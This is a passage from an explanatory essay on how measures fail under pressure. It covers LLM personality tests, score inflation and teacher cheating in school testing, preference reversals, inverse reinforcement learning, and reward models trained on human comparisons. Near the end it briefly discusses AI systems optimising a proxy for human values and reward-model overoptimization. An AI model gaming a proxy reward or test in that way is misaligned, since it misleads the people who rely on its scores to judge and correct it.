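In people, answers to these questionnaires tend to fall into five groups, which is why psychologists speak of five traits. The second and more damaging result is that four of the five traits collapsed into one in the models, with correlations of 0.92 or more. A questionnaire that doesn't separate agreeableness from conscientiousness in the models lacks discriminant validity for them, however well it works on people. Zierahn and colleagues also compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions, and found that this training shifted scores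 towards socially desirable traits. One plausible reading is that the merged dimension mostly reflects how favourably a model has learned to describe itself. They had already argued on conceptual grounds, in *LLMs Aren't Human* (2026), that models' answers to personality tests don't fully meet any of six defining characteristics of personality.

A test's scores can be consistent without predicting behaviour. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers gave models personas to adopt and then a Big Five personality questionnaire. Cronbach's alpha, the usual index of whether a scale's items agree with one another, averaged between 0.79 and 0.86 for the five traits, which matches the figures for people. But the correlation between the scores and the models' behaviour was only about 0.06 to 0.07, so the scores accounted for less than half of one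 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

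## School test scores under pressure to rise

Around 1970 the school authorities in Texarkana, on the border between Texas and Arkansas, hired private contractors to teach children who had fallen behind. The contractors' pay depended on how much each child's score rose on an achievement test. An outside evaluator discovered that they were teaching the answers to questions on the final test. The contractors replied that everyone had agreed to define the goal as a higher score on that one test.

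Donald Campbell, who had proposed the check on traits and methods with Fiske, called this an "operational-definitionalist" argument. The argument is sound if one accepts the strong claim, but most people thought it scandalous. Wedgwood earned nothing extra when his clay gave a high reading, and Warner's rats did not know that he was counting. In schools, the pay or jobs of the people who produce the scores may depend on them.

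### Campbell's law and Goodhart's

Campbell discussed Texarkana in a paper for a 1974 seminar on social research and public policy, held by Dartmouth College and the OECD. American officials had begun to judge programmes, police forces and schools by statistics, and he proposed two "pessimistic laws" about the result. The more people rely on a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to monitor. People now cite the two together as Campbell's law.

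He used police forces as an example of both. Officials judged some forces by their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. The police could raise this rate by recording complaints only after solving them, which corrupted the number. They could corrupt both the number and the justice system by offering a burglar caught in the act a lighter sentence for each unsolved burglary he confessed to, including some he probably had not committed.

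Campbell admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal. He compared, for example, elections and the census in Chicago. The city took elaborate precautions against fraud in elections and few in the census, yet people distrusted the vote counts and trusted the census. He thought they were right, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while politicians had until recently made little use of the census.

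Goodhart made his remark about monetary statistics a year later, at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. The paper *Goodhart's law* quotes a summary credited to Governor Bouey of the Bank of Canada: "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us."

Campbell's law covers more than Goodhart's, though writers often treat them as one. Both are about measures becoming unreliable under pressure, but Campbell's is also about damage to the activity being measured. A teacher who teaches maths well all year and then secretly corrects her pupils' answer sheets makes the scores misleading without reducing what the pupils know. If she instead drops half the syllabus to drill them for the test, the scores are misleading and the pupils also learn less maths.

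Neither law implies that pressure always makes things worse. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes how optimising a metric can improve a system up to a point, after which further optimisation is useless or harmful.

### How a second test separates the causes

A pupil's maths score can rise because she has learnt more maths, because her teacher has moved time from topics the test leaves out to topics it covers, because she has practised its style of question, or because somebody has altered her answers. The score alone does not distinguish these causes, but a second test can if the causes would produce different results on it, which is the logic of converging operations.

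| Why the first score rose | Same test, supervised | Same topics, new question styles | Wider range of topics and styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the subject | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gain remains |
| More time on tested topics | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gain shrinks |
| Practice on question style | Gain remains | Gain shrinks | Gain shrinks |
| Altered answers | Gain disappears | Gain disappears | Gain disappears |

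These causes occur together in real classrooms, so a second test usually shows how much of a gain carries over but doesn't identify a single cause. It can also miss losses in other subjects. If a school makes time for extra maths by cancelling science lessons, the gain may appear on every maths test, and only a science test will show what the pupils lost.

### One district's old test

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, ran this kind of check on third-graders in a large, poor urban district. The district used one commercial multiple-choice test until 1986, then switched to another. It tested students in the seventh month of the school year and published each school's results in grade equivalents. A grade equivalent of 3.7 is the national average for third-graders in that month.

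In 1986 the median school scored 4.25 in maths on the old test. On the new test it scored 3.7 in 1987 and 4.3 by 1990. Part of the drop came from the new test's more recent and harder norms. The district could reasonably have announced that its schools had recovered.

In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 pupils in 36 schools. The median school scored 3.83, about four months below the 1986 result on the identical test. Converted to norms as recent as the new test's, that score was 3.7, about six months below the same schools' official score. If the recovery in scores since 1987 had reflected better maths, it should have appeared on the old test too.

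The pupils might not have tried on the researchers' tests, because those tests did not count. To check this, the researchers gave another sample of about 135 pupils a parallel form of the current test, with different questions of the same kind, a few weeks after the official one. The median maths score was 4.8, against 4.9 on the official test, and the reading and vocabulary scores were equally close, so low effort is an unlikely explanation. The result also suggests that teachers had not mainly been teaching the exact questions on the official test. However, these pupils had just sat a similar test, and that practice could have hidden a small effect of low effort or of such teaching.

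Changes in the makeup of the student body are also unlikely to explain the fall on the old test. Minority enrolment in the typical school had changed by less than two percentage points since 1986, and schools' results on the old test were almost unrelated to changes in the number of pupils receiving free lunches.

The researchers also wrote a test that covered the same content as the district's but included open-ended questions and questions with more than one right answer. Such questions are harder for everyone, so the researchers put the two tests on one scale using results from two other districts, where the current test did not carry high stakes. The pupils scored seven months and 15 percentile points lower on the new questions in maths, and three months and seven points lower in reading. Since the topics were the same, practice on the style of question probably accounts for much of the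 gap.

The results for reading were less consistent. In reading, pupils who took both the current and the old test did about as well on each, ranking at the 42nd and 38th percentiles, whereas in maths they ranked at the 67th and 51st. But the median school's reading score on the current test had risen by only one month since 1987, so there was hardly any gain that coaching could have caused.

Inflation also varied greatly between schools. In one school, the median third-grader's official maths score was 8.4, a typical score for an eighth-grader, while no school's median on the old test exceeded 5.1. The current test's scale stretched high scores, which explains some of the difference. Even so, five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower on the old test, so parents comparing schools by the official results could have badly misjudged them.

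*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this research, objects that the evidence for score inflation is thin and that this study does not identify its district or tests. (Lake Wobegon is a fictional town where all the children are above average. In 1988 J. J. Cannell had reported that almost every American state claimed above-average scores.) The objection is fair, since nobody outside the team can repeat the analysis. Koretz and colleagues had promised confidentiality because districts feared the political consequences, and one of their main districts withdrew weeks before testing.

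In this paper, the team inferred changes in teaching from the gap between the scores, not from classroom visits. Lorrie Shepard, a member of the team, later described other evidence in *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. She wrote that when schools tested pupils only on simple skills, teachers did not spend time on more demanding ones. This harm, described in Campbell's second law, can occur even if every score is accurate.

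### The Texas miracle

The Texas evidence is easier to check because both tests are named. From 1994 the state tested pupils in most grades on the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS). Pupils had to pass it to graduate from high school, and the results affected how teachers and principals were evaluated and sometimes how much they were paid. Teachers gave the test to their own classes. The state published the questions each year and used very similar ones the next year. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle".

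In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) compared these gains with those on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). Outside staff give NAEP to a sample of pupils, each of whom answers only some of the questions, and no pupil or school receives a score. Like Campbell's census, NAEP gives hardly anyone a reason to cheat.

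An effect size is the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation. Small classes in Tennessee, for example, had raised third-graders' reading by about 0.25. Between 1994 and 1998, the reading scores of Texas fourth-graders on NAEP, a national test, rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, much like the rest of the country. On TAAS, the state's own test, the gains ranged from 0.31 to 0.49.

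The two tests also gave different results on racial inequality. On NAEP, the average white fourth-grader in 1998 scored a full standard deviation higher in reading than the average black fourth-grader, and the gap had widened slightly since 1994. On TAAS, the gap was about half that size and shrinking, and state officials had claimed credit for closing it. Klein and colleagues thought that schools with many poor and minority pupils might be drilling harder for TAAS, and also that the test was too easy for some pupils. Children already near full marks cannot raise their scores much, so the score gap can narrow without the others catching up in reading.

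Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools a few weeks after TAAS. Pupils' TAAS maths scores correlated 0.81 with their TAAS reading scores but only 0.46 with their scores on an open-ended maths test. By Campbell and Fiske's standard that is a bad result, because scores in two subjects tested by one method correlated more strongly than scores in one subject tested by two methods.

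When the researchers averaged the scores by school, the correlation between the two maths tests was 0.02, while correlations among the three other tests ranged from 0.71 to 0.88. With only 20 schools, chance could easily shift a correlation by 0.4, but probably not by 0.7. The researchers had not chosen the schools to represent Texas and were reluctant to generalise from them.

None of this proves that the NAEP results were right. The two tests covered somewhat different material, and pupils may have learnt things from the Texas syllabus that NAEP did not cover. Klein and colleagues accepted this, but doubted that reading and maths could be so different in Texas from everywhere else. Their doubt is most convincing for reading, where a state syllabus has less room to differ.

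Earlier the same year, another RAND team, led by David Grissmer, had praised Texas's results on NAEP. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes the two reports as in direct conflict and notes that the second came out two weeks before a presidential election in which the governor of Texas was a candidate. The conflict is smaller than it looked, because Grissmer's team compared states after allowing for differences between their pupils, while Klein's compared gains on two tests. Texas pupils could have done well for their circumstances while TAAS exaggerated how fast they were improving. Klein's team also found that fourth-grade maths on NAEP improved by 0.25 to 0.43 between 1992 and 1996, which was well above the national gain but below the gain on TAAS.

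### Altered answers

Neither study could show how much of the inflation came from cheating. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5 per cent of Chicago's elementary school classrooms each year. They used pupils' answers to every question on the city's tests from 1993 to 2000 to look for two signs of cheating. One was a large jump in a class's scores followed by a small gain or a fall the next year, because gains from cheating do not carry over. The other was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as half a weak class giving the same correct answers to a run of hard questions.

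In most classes, suspicious answers and large temporary jumps in scores had little to do with each other, but the jumps suddenly became much more common among the classes with the most suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt used the weak relationship in ordinary classes to estimate how many of these jumps would have happened without cheating, and counted the rest as cheating. The method found no cheating when they shuffled pupils into imaginary classes. When they altered answers themselves, correcting three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, it caught only 4 per cent of cases, so their estimate is probably too low.

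In 1996 Chicago began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of pupils reached national norms in reading. It then made some pupils repeat a year if they scored too low in reading or maths. Cheating rose sharply in low-achieving classes but not in average or better ones, whose schools were at little risk of probation.

In 2002 the school system let Jacob and Levitt retest more than 100 classes under supervision, a few weeks after the official test. The table gives the average gains since the previous spring, in the test's own units. The city's average gain on the official test was 14.3 in reading and 16.9 in maths.

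| Classes | Reading, official | Reading, retest | Maths, official | Maths, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains, suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Ordinary gains, suspicious answers | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains, normal answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |

Classes with unusually large gains tend to slip back even without cheating, because some of them were lucky. But the classes with normal answers also had large gains and kept nearly all of them, which is strong evidence that the method identified cheating.

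Jacob and Levitt described the classes that kept their gains as having good teachers, but the retest cannot establish that. It used the same kind of test, so pupils who had spent months practising its style of question would also have kept their gains. To distinguish good teaching from coaching for the test, they would have needed something like Koretz's old test or his open-ended questions.

### Real gains in maths

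Pressure can also make pupils learn more. The federal No Child Left Behind Act, which Congress passed in 2001, required states to test elementary pupils every year, rate schools by the results and intervene in those that did not improve enough. Some states already had such systems, so the law changed less for them. In *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, Dee and Jacob (2009) compared how scores changed in these states and in the others after the law passed. They used NAEP scores, which coaching for a state test should not raise much.

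By 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade maths scores by 0.22 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. Eighth-grade maths also improved, particularly among groups that had done badly in the past, but Dee and Jacob found no evidence of gains in reading in either grade. In *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools* (2010), they reported that the gains for younger pupils were greatest among the disadvantaged. These estimates assume that, without the law, scores in the two groups of states would have followed their earlier trends. Even so, they are good evidence that pressure on test scores can do more than inflate them.

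Maths was also the subject in which Koretz and colleagues found the most inflation. Children learn most of their maths at school but pick up words and reading at home too, so teachers under pressure can probably change maths scores more than reading scores, both by teaching and by coaching. A large gain on a state test could come from teaching, coaching or both.

### A measure whose errors move

Wedgwood's clay pyrometer was badly wrong at high temperatures, but in the same way each time, so chemists could correct his old readings once they had compared it with a gas thermometer. Nobody could draw up a lasting correction for TAAS, because the error depended on how teachers responded to the test, which could change every year. The error would also have differed between schools, as it did in Koretz's district. Bridgman wanted scientists to establish that two measures agree before giving them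 one name. That agreement can end as soon as one of the measures has consequences, so people have to keep checking it while the pressure lasts.

If the strong claim is true, the old and new tests in Koretz's district define two kinds of maths, so nobody can call the official score inflated. Koretz and colleagues suspected that few citizens or policymakers were interested in "mathematics as tested by Test B but not Test C".

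A strict operationalist's best defence is that the authorities chose a poor operation. They could define achievement in maths as a pupil's expected score on a bank of many thousands of questions in many styles, and test each pupil on a random sample. Drilling for such a test would be hard to distinguish from learning maths. This is good advice, and Klein and colleagues recommended question banks of this size. But whoever chooses the questions will want to know whether the bank leaves out any important maths, and they cannot ask that under the strong claim.

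Making the second test the new target would not solve the problem either. If Texas had paid teachers by NAEP results, they would have had the same reason to prepare pupils for NAEP. Campbell described how Soviet planners tried several measures of factory output, each of which had been useful before it became a goal. A nail factory would make only its largest nails when the target was weight, and only its smallest when the target was the number of items.

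Klein and colleagues proposed using one set of measures for decisions about pupils and another, with sampling and outside administrators, for decisions about teachers and schools. They also proposed periodic audits with external tests. An audit can carry penalties and still be informative if the people under pressure cannot control it. Chicago disciplined several teachers and principals after its 2002 retests, but the retests were still informative because supervision had prevented anyone from altering the answers.

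## Preferences defined by choices

An official who doubts a school's maths scores can set a second test, because most people roughly agree on what maths is. An economist studying a shopper's preferences has no such agreement to rely on, and the shopper's own account may be careless or flattering. Economists used to explain purchases by utility, the satisfaction that goods give, which nobody could measure. By the 1930s they had realised they needed only the order in which a person ranks baskets of goods, because any set of numbers that keeps that order predicts the same purchases.

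In 1938 Paul Samuelson, then a young economist at Harvard, where Bridgman taught physics, tried to do without the ranking in the shopper's head as well. *Foundations of Paul Samuelson's Revealed Preference Theory* (2006) describes his programme as an attempt to dispense with the concept of utility. He started from what people buy. If a shopper buys one basket when she could have afforded another, she has "revealed" a preference for the first, as he put it ten years later. In 1947 he complained that few economists had tried to derive "operationally meaningful theorems", by which he meant hypotheses that observation could conceivably refute. This is a looser requirement than Bridgman's.

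### Two baskets and two sets of prices

Samuelson needed one condition. If a shopper buys basket A when basket B costs no more, she may buy B at another time only if A then costs more than B. For example, A might be two loaves and four bags of apples, and B four loaves and two bags.

| | Loaf | Bag of apples | Cost of A | Cost of B | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | £1 | £2 | £10 | £8 | A |
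| Week 2, consistent | £1 | £4 | £18 | £12 | B |
| Week 2, inconsistent | £2 | £1 | £8 | £10 | B |

She bought A in week 1 when she could have had B for less, so her choice reveals that she prefers A. If apples then rise to £4, buying B does not reveal a preference for B over A, because A would have cost her more. But if she pays £10 for B when A costs £8, she has chosen each basket over the other when the other cost less. In symbols, with p₁ and p₂ for the prices in the two weeks and p·A for the cost of A at prices p, someone who buys A when p₁·A ≥ p₁·B can consistently buy B later only if p₂·A > p₂·B.

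An economist can run this test on till receipts, and a shopper who fails it has no preferences in Samuelson's sense. That makes it better than a definition of intelligence as the score on one test, which no one's answers could contradict.

The condition also has practical uses. If a pensioner's income rises just enough to buy last year's basket of goods at this year's prices, anything she chooses instead must be at least as good in her own view. If her tastes have stayed the same, a government can therefore conclude, without asking her, that the rise in prices has not made her worse off.

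Consistent choices between pairs of baskets do not guarantee a full ranking, because someone could choose A over B, B over C and C over A. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker added a condition that ruled out such cycles of any length, and proved that the theory was then logically equivalent to the theory of ranked utility. Most economists thought this successfully completed Samuelson's programme. It was an odd success for an attempt to dispense with utility, because a shopper who meets Houthakker's condition behaves exactly as she would if she had a utility ranking.

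### Sen's objections

The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1973 that the theory had always relied on preferences in people's heads. Purchases can't contradict each other the way statements can, so buying A one week and B the next looks inconsistent only to someone who already assumes that each purchase expresses a lasting ranking. Most economists would explain the last row of the table by suggesting that the shopper's tastes had changed or that she had guests, and both explanations refer to something other than her purchases.

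Sen also used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, although both do better if neither confesses than if both do. If both keep silent because they think it wrong to betray a partner, an observer who infers preferences from choices will conclude that each cares about the other's sentence. But each may care only about their own sentence and be following a rule against betrayal.

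He took this further in "Rational Fools" (1977) with a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first boy complains, the second asks which he would have taken. He says the small one, and the second replies that he has no reason to complain, since that is the one he got. The reply is fair if the first boy would have taken the small apple because he enjoyed seeing his friend do well. If he would have taken it out of good manners, he is worse off with the small apple, but his choice would not have shown this.

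In a passage that *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces, Sen writes that economists expect one preference ranking to reflect a person's interests, represent his welfare, summarise his idea of what ought to happen and describe his actual choices. He concludes that someone with no use for the distinctions between these "must be a bit of a fool".

By 1993, in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen called the idea of consistency within choices "essentially confused", because nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without referring to objectives, values or norms. His example was a dinner guest who politely declines the last apple in a bowl but would take one if there were two. She chooses nothing over an apple in the first case and an apple over nothing in the second, which breaks the consistency condition, but her behaviour makes sense as politeness.

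An economist can answer that "the last apple" and "an apple that leaves another in the bowl" are different things, so the guest never ranked the same pair twice. This is reasonable, but if every change of circumstance makes a new option, no choices can ever conflict and the condition forbids nothing. The economist knows that politeness is a good reason to separate the two apples, and that the day of the week usually isn't, because he knows what guests care about.

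The best defence of revealed preference is to claim less for it. According to *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, choice is the primitive concept in the theory and a preference ordering is only a formal representation of it. Economists who stick to this say that people buy as though they had a ranking, and use the ranking to predict what they will buy next. Sen's examples of the boys and the prisoners don't count against them, because they claim nothing about welfare or motives. But they also can't draw the conclusion about the pensioner, which requires that what she would choose is good for her. Economists who advise governments usually want to draw such conclusions.

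### Choosing a bet and pricing it

These objections concern what choices reveal about something else. Two ways of observing a choice can also give opposite rankings, a discovery that was more awkward for the theory. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) built pairs of bets with equal or nearly equal expected values (the average result over many plays). In each pair, one bet offered a good chance of a small win and the other a smaller chance of a large one. Three of the pairs were these.

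| Safe bet | Expected value | Long shot | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% to win $4, 1% to lose $1 | $3.95 | 33% to win $16, 67% to lose $2 | $3.94 |
| 80% to win $2, 20% to lose $1 | $1.40 | 20% to win $9, 80% to lose $0.50 | $1.40 |
| 80% to win $4, 20% to lose $0.50 | $3.10 | 10% to win $40, 90% to lose $1 | $3.10 |

For the first pair, the sums are 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = 3.95 and 0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2 = 3.94.

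In the first experiment, 173 male students imagined playing the bets and picked the one they preferred from each pair. After an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. If a student has a single value for each bet, he should ask more for the bet he chose. The students chose the safe bet about half the time, but they put the higher price on the long shot in 88 per cent of cases. Whenever they had chosen the safe bet, 127 students (73 per cent) later asked more for the long shot. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but asking more for the safe bet, was rare, and 144 students never made it.

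The students rated how strongly they preferred each chosen bet on a scale from 1 to 4. The average was about 3 whether or not they later reversed, so indifference does not explain the reversals.

Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested whether the students had one true preference and simply made mistakes. Let p be the chance that a student truly prefers the safe bet. Suppose he gets his own preference wrong with one fixed probability when choosing and another when pricing. Four outcomes are possible. In the first experiment, students favoured the safe bet both times in 8.5 per cent of cases (a) and the long shot both times in 45.9 per cent (d). They chose the safe bet and priced the long shot higher in 42.5 per cent (b), and did the reverse in 3.1 per cent (c). The two error rates cancel out of the algebra, which leaves

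p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c)).

With these figures the right-hand side is about 0.29. But p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, when p is one half, so no true preference with errors of this kind could have produced the answers. The model uses the same error rates for every student and every pair, so this result rules out only the simplest kind of carelessness.

In a second experiment with 49 pairs of bets, other students gave the highest price they would pay to play each bet. Reversals were less common but still occurred. The sizes of the wins and losses varied between pairs. Students chose the safe bet 73 per cent of the time when the long shot carried the larger loss and only 34 per cent of the time otherwise, but the size of the loss had no such effect on their prices. The size of the long shot's win affected prices but made almost no difference to choices.

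Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually by too little. A choice between two bets offers no such starting point. In the first experiment, the average price was 7 cents below expected value for safe bets and $3.56 above it for long shots.

### Real money and a money pump

Imaginary bets give people little reason to think hard, so the third experiment used a roulette wheel and real winnings. Each of 14 students chose from every pair of bets three times. Before the third choice, which was binding, the experimenter reminded him of the first two. Each student also named a selling price for each bet, and the wheel produced a random offer. If the offer was at least as high as his price, he sold the bet for the amount offered, and otherwise he played it. Under these rules a student does best by naming exactly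 what the bet is worth to him. If he asks more, he may have to play a bet when he would rather have the money. Six students reversed at every opportunity and five sometimes did.

The experimenter then interviewed 11 of them and tried to talk them out of it. Those who were not persuaded were told about a "money pump". Suppose a student says that the long shot is worth $7 and the safe bet $4, yet would rather play the safe bet. He should be willing to buy the long shot for $7, swap it for the safe bet, and sell that back for $4. He then has no bet and $3 less, and the experimenter can repeat the trades. Six students changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing about the pump. Two refused and insisted that their answers showed how they felt. One student, after some thought, said that choosing and evaluating were "two different models", which he did not intend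 to change.

In a follow-up, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversals among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, so inexperience with gambling was not the cause.

In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists Grether and Plott set out "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed explanations that would have left economic theory unharmed, such as weak incentives, confusion, indifference, and the possibility that students suspected the earlier experimenters, who were psychologists, of deceiving them. Their experiments controlled for these and the effect survived. Among students who chose the safe bet, 56 per cent reversed when they were paid a flat fee, and about 70 per cent when their answers affected their earnings. Grether and Plott reported that they had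 failed, but they did not recommend abandoning the theory of preference, since they knew of no other that covered as much.

Economists later made preference reversals less frequent, a result Collins and James (2015) credit to Cox and Grether (1996). Collins and James argue that the form of the question and random variation in people's choices together explain reversals. How often reversals occur therefore depends on the setting, but the difference between choosing and pricing is still part of the explanation.

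### Which procedure is at fault?

Adding a third procedure, as in converging operations, is one way to find out whether the fault lies in the pricing or the choosing. In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) offered people sure sums of money as well as bets. Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but prices the safe bet at $4 and the long shot at $7. He is then offered a choice between the long shot and $5 in cash. If he takes the cash, he has overpriced the long shot, since he had said it was worth $7. If he takes the long shot, and also takes $5 over the safe bet, his choices are circular and the fault lies in the choosing.

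Only about a tenth of the reversals came from circular preferences of this kind. In nearly two-thirds, people had overpriced the long shot and made no other error. Tversky and colleagues concluded that the main cause was a failure of "procedure invariance", the assumption that equivalent ways of asking give the same ranking. They proposed that people give more weight to the payoff when they answer in dollars, because the payoff is in dollars too.

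They found similar reversals between payments at different dates, where people choose one future payment but put a higher cash value on another. Li and Loomes (2022), in *Revisiting the diagnosis of intertemporal preference reversals*, found about as many even after allowing for considerable imprecision in people's answers, but disputed the cause. In their data, many of the choices did form cycles, with people preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, and people overvalued both payments. The claim that pricing is the faulty procedure therefore has better support for bets than for delayed payments.

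### One preference, two, or none

A strict operationalist can accept these results by treating "preferred when choosing" and "preferred when pricing" as two concepts, so that a student may hold one ranking by each. Bridgman found the same fragmentation with length, and the student who spoke of two models would have agreed with it. But this doesn't help Samuelson's programme. Naming a selling price under the roulette rules in effect commits a student to a long list of choices between the bet and a sum of money, so both rankings come from choices, and the theory gives no reason to favour one over the other. It also has to treat the nine students who corrected themselves as having swapped one preference for another, when most of them seem to have thought they had spotted a mistake.

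A second position is that each student has a true preference and at least one procedure distorts it. The results on overpricing favour this for bets, and the money people would lose gives it some independent support. Someone who repeatedly refuses $5 for a bet that pays $3.94 on average will end up poorer, whatever he thinks of the thrill. But the overpricing experiment used choices to check the prices, so it showed that prices are inconsistent with choices, not that the choices are right. Daniell could check Wedgwood's clay against the fuel a furnace burned. The nearest equivalents for preferences are what people say after reflection and whether they regret the result, and these can also depend on how someone asks.

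On the third view, people often have no ranking until someone asks, and they construct one from whatever the question makes prominent. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, asks how preferences can be defined, and "in what sense do they exist", if different ways of eliciting them produce different orders. The evidence about wins and losses fits this view well. This does not make preferences arbitrary. If one bet has a better chance of a bigger win and a smaller loss, people will both choose it and price it higher. Most people can also rank their usual breakfasts consistently, however an experimenter asks.

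The three positions partly conflict and partly describe different cases. For familiar things, where many ways of asking give the same answer, it is reasonable to speak of a true preference and of mistakes about it. For two odd bets with the same expected value, there may be no correct preference, only a need to avoid the money pump. The strong claim is the least useful of the three in both cases, because it leaves out the agreement between methods in the first and does not address the money pump in the second.

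### Inferring values for a machine

AI researchers took up Samuelson's idea under the name inverse reinforcement learning. A program analyses someone's behaviour and infers a reward function that would make that behaviour sensible. The reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. If this works, engineers don't need to write down what people want.

In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot determine what a person wants. His behaviour depends on what he wants and on how he turns wants into actions, which they called his planner. An observer sees only the resulting actions. The student who chose the safe bet and overpriced the long shot may want the safe bet and be bad at pricing. He may want the long shot and be too frightened of losses when he chooses. He may want nothing and answer by habit. Or he may want to do as badly as possible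 and be extremely bad at achieving that. With a suitable planner, each account fits everything he did, and more observations of the same kind would not show which is right.

When theories fit equally well, scientists usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this fails for inferring what people want from their behaviour. Some absurd accounts, such as one in which the person wants nothing and merely produces the behaviour, are about as simple as any, whereas a realistic account has to describe human weaknesses in detail. They concluded that the program needs assumptions about people that it cannot get from watching them.

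Nobody supposes that the student really wants to lose, so how much this result matters in practice depends on how hard the assumptions are to supply. People constantly make such assumptions about each other, for example that a man who walks into a glass door did not want to. But these assumptions come from shared human experience, and no one has written them all down. Samuelson's theory amounts to one extreme assumption of this kind, that the planner never makes mistakes.

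Some researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people want, draw a stronger conclusion. Goodhart's law is usually stated in terms of a proxy U and a target V. For a system that learns human values, V would be what people truly value, and these researchers deny that such a V exists. A person is a physical system, and inferring values from it requires deciding which parts count as the person, which of his conflicting answers to trust and how to extend his preferences to situations he has never met. Different decisions give different values. On this view one can only compare inferred sets of values with each other, and the danger lies in conditions where sets that used to agree start to disagree, or where it no longer makes sense to describe people as having preferences.

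Critics reply that this shows only that values are hard to infer. A model of a person as having beliefs and desires will never fit exactly, but it may fit well enough. They add that the case for worrying about Goodhart's law does not depend on true values existing. It assumes a true value V only to show that a system that optimizes a proxy can go wrong even when there is a right answer. If there is no right answer, the problem gets worse, or at least remains.

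The critics are right that the warning still holds, but whether it gets worse depends on how far the system pushes beyond ordinary life. Almost every U would miss V if V were a single exact ranking, but a system has more room to be acceptable if many rankings would do. In ordinary cases those rankings mostly agree. For example, however one infers a man's values, he will want his broken leg set. The rankings disagree about, say, a drug that would make him content with whatever happened to him. The critics' worry is justified in such cases, because a system that ranks these outcomes highly relies on one way of inferring his values when other ways give a different answer and nothing determines which is correct. Bridgman's advice not to trust a concept beyond the range already tried applies here, and it doesn't depend on his theory of meaning.

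Researchers have also applied something like Samuelson's method to language models. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility function to the answers. The choices became more consistent as the models became more capable. The same year Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that the preferences models express can shift a great deal with the format of the question. Both results can be true, as Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment shows. Their students priced bets very consistently, and 70 per cent of them never put a higher price on the safe bet, but that consistency did not carry over to choosing.

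Developers meet the same problem when they ask people to judge a model's answers, since the judges can either mark each answer or say which of two is better. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), Hritik Bansal, John Dang and Aditya Grover compared the two methods and found that they disagreed about 60 per cent of the time. Ties probably account for a good part of this, since picking winners at random would produce disagreement only half the time. But some of the disagreement was systematic, as people gave higher marks to denser answers yet favoured accuracy when they compared two answers side by side. A model trained on comparisons also beat one trained on marks when the evaluators made comparisons, but not when they gave marks.

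## Reward models learned from human judgements

Developers who ask people which of two answers is better have to turn those judgements into a number that a training algorithm can increase. They do this with a reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single score instead of text. The score should predict which answers people will prefer.

### From comparisons to a score

Most developers connect scores to choices with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has the score a and answer B the score b, the probability that a judge prefers A is

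P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

If two options have equal scores, the formula gives each a probability of one half of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a probability of 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 gives it 95 per cent. Training goes through the recorded comparisons and adjusts the reward model to make the judges' choices more probable. Suppose A leads B by 1. If the judge chose A, the adjustment widens the lead a little. If the judge chose B, the adjustment narrows it nearly three times as strongly, because the formula had made that choice unlikely.

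Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Researchers usually set the zero at the average score of the model's answers before training. The formula also assumes that one number per answer can account for every judge's choices. If the judges' choices are circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, no scores can reproduce them, and the reward model treats the pattern as noise.

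The developers then use the reward model to train a second language model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the loop. The language model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the program subtracts a penalty for how far the language model has moved from a reference copy of itself. A reinforcement learning algorithm then makes answers that score well after the penalty more likely, and the loop repeats with the updated model. No person sees most of these answers. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that developers use a reward model because asking people about every answer would take too long.

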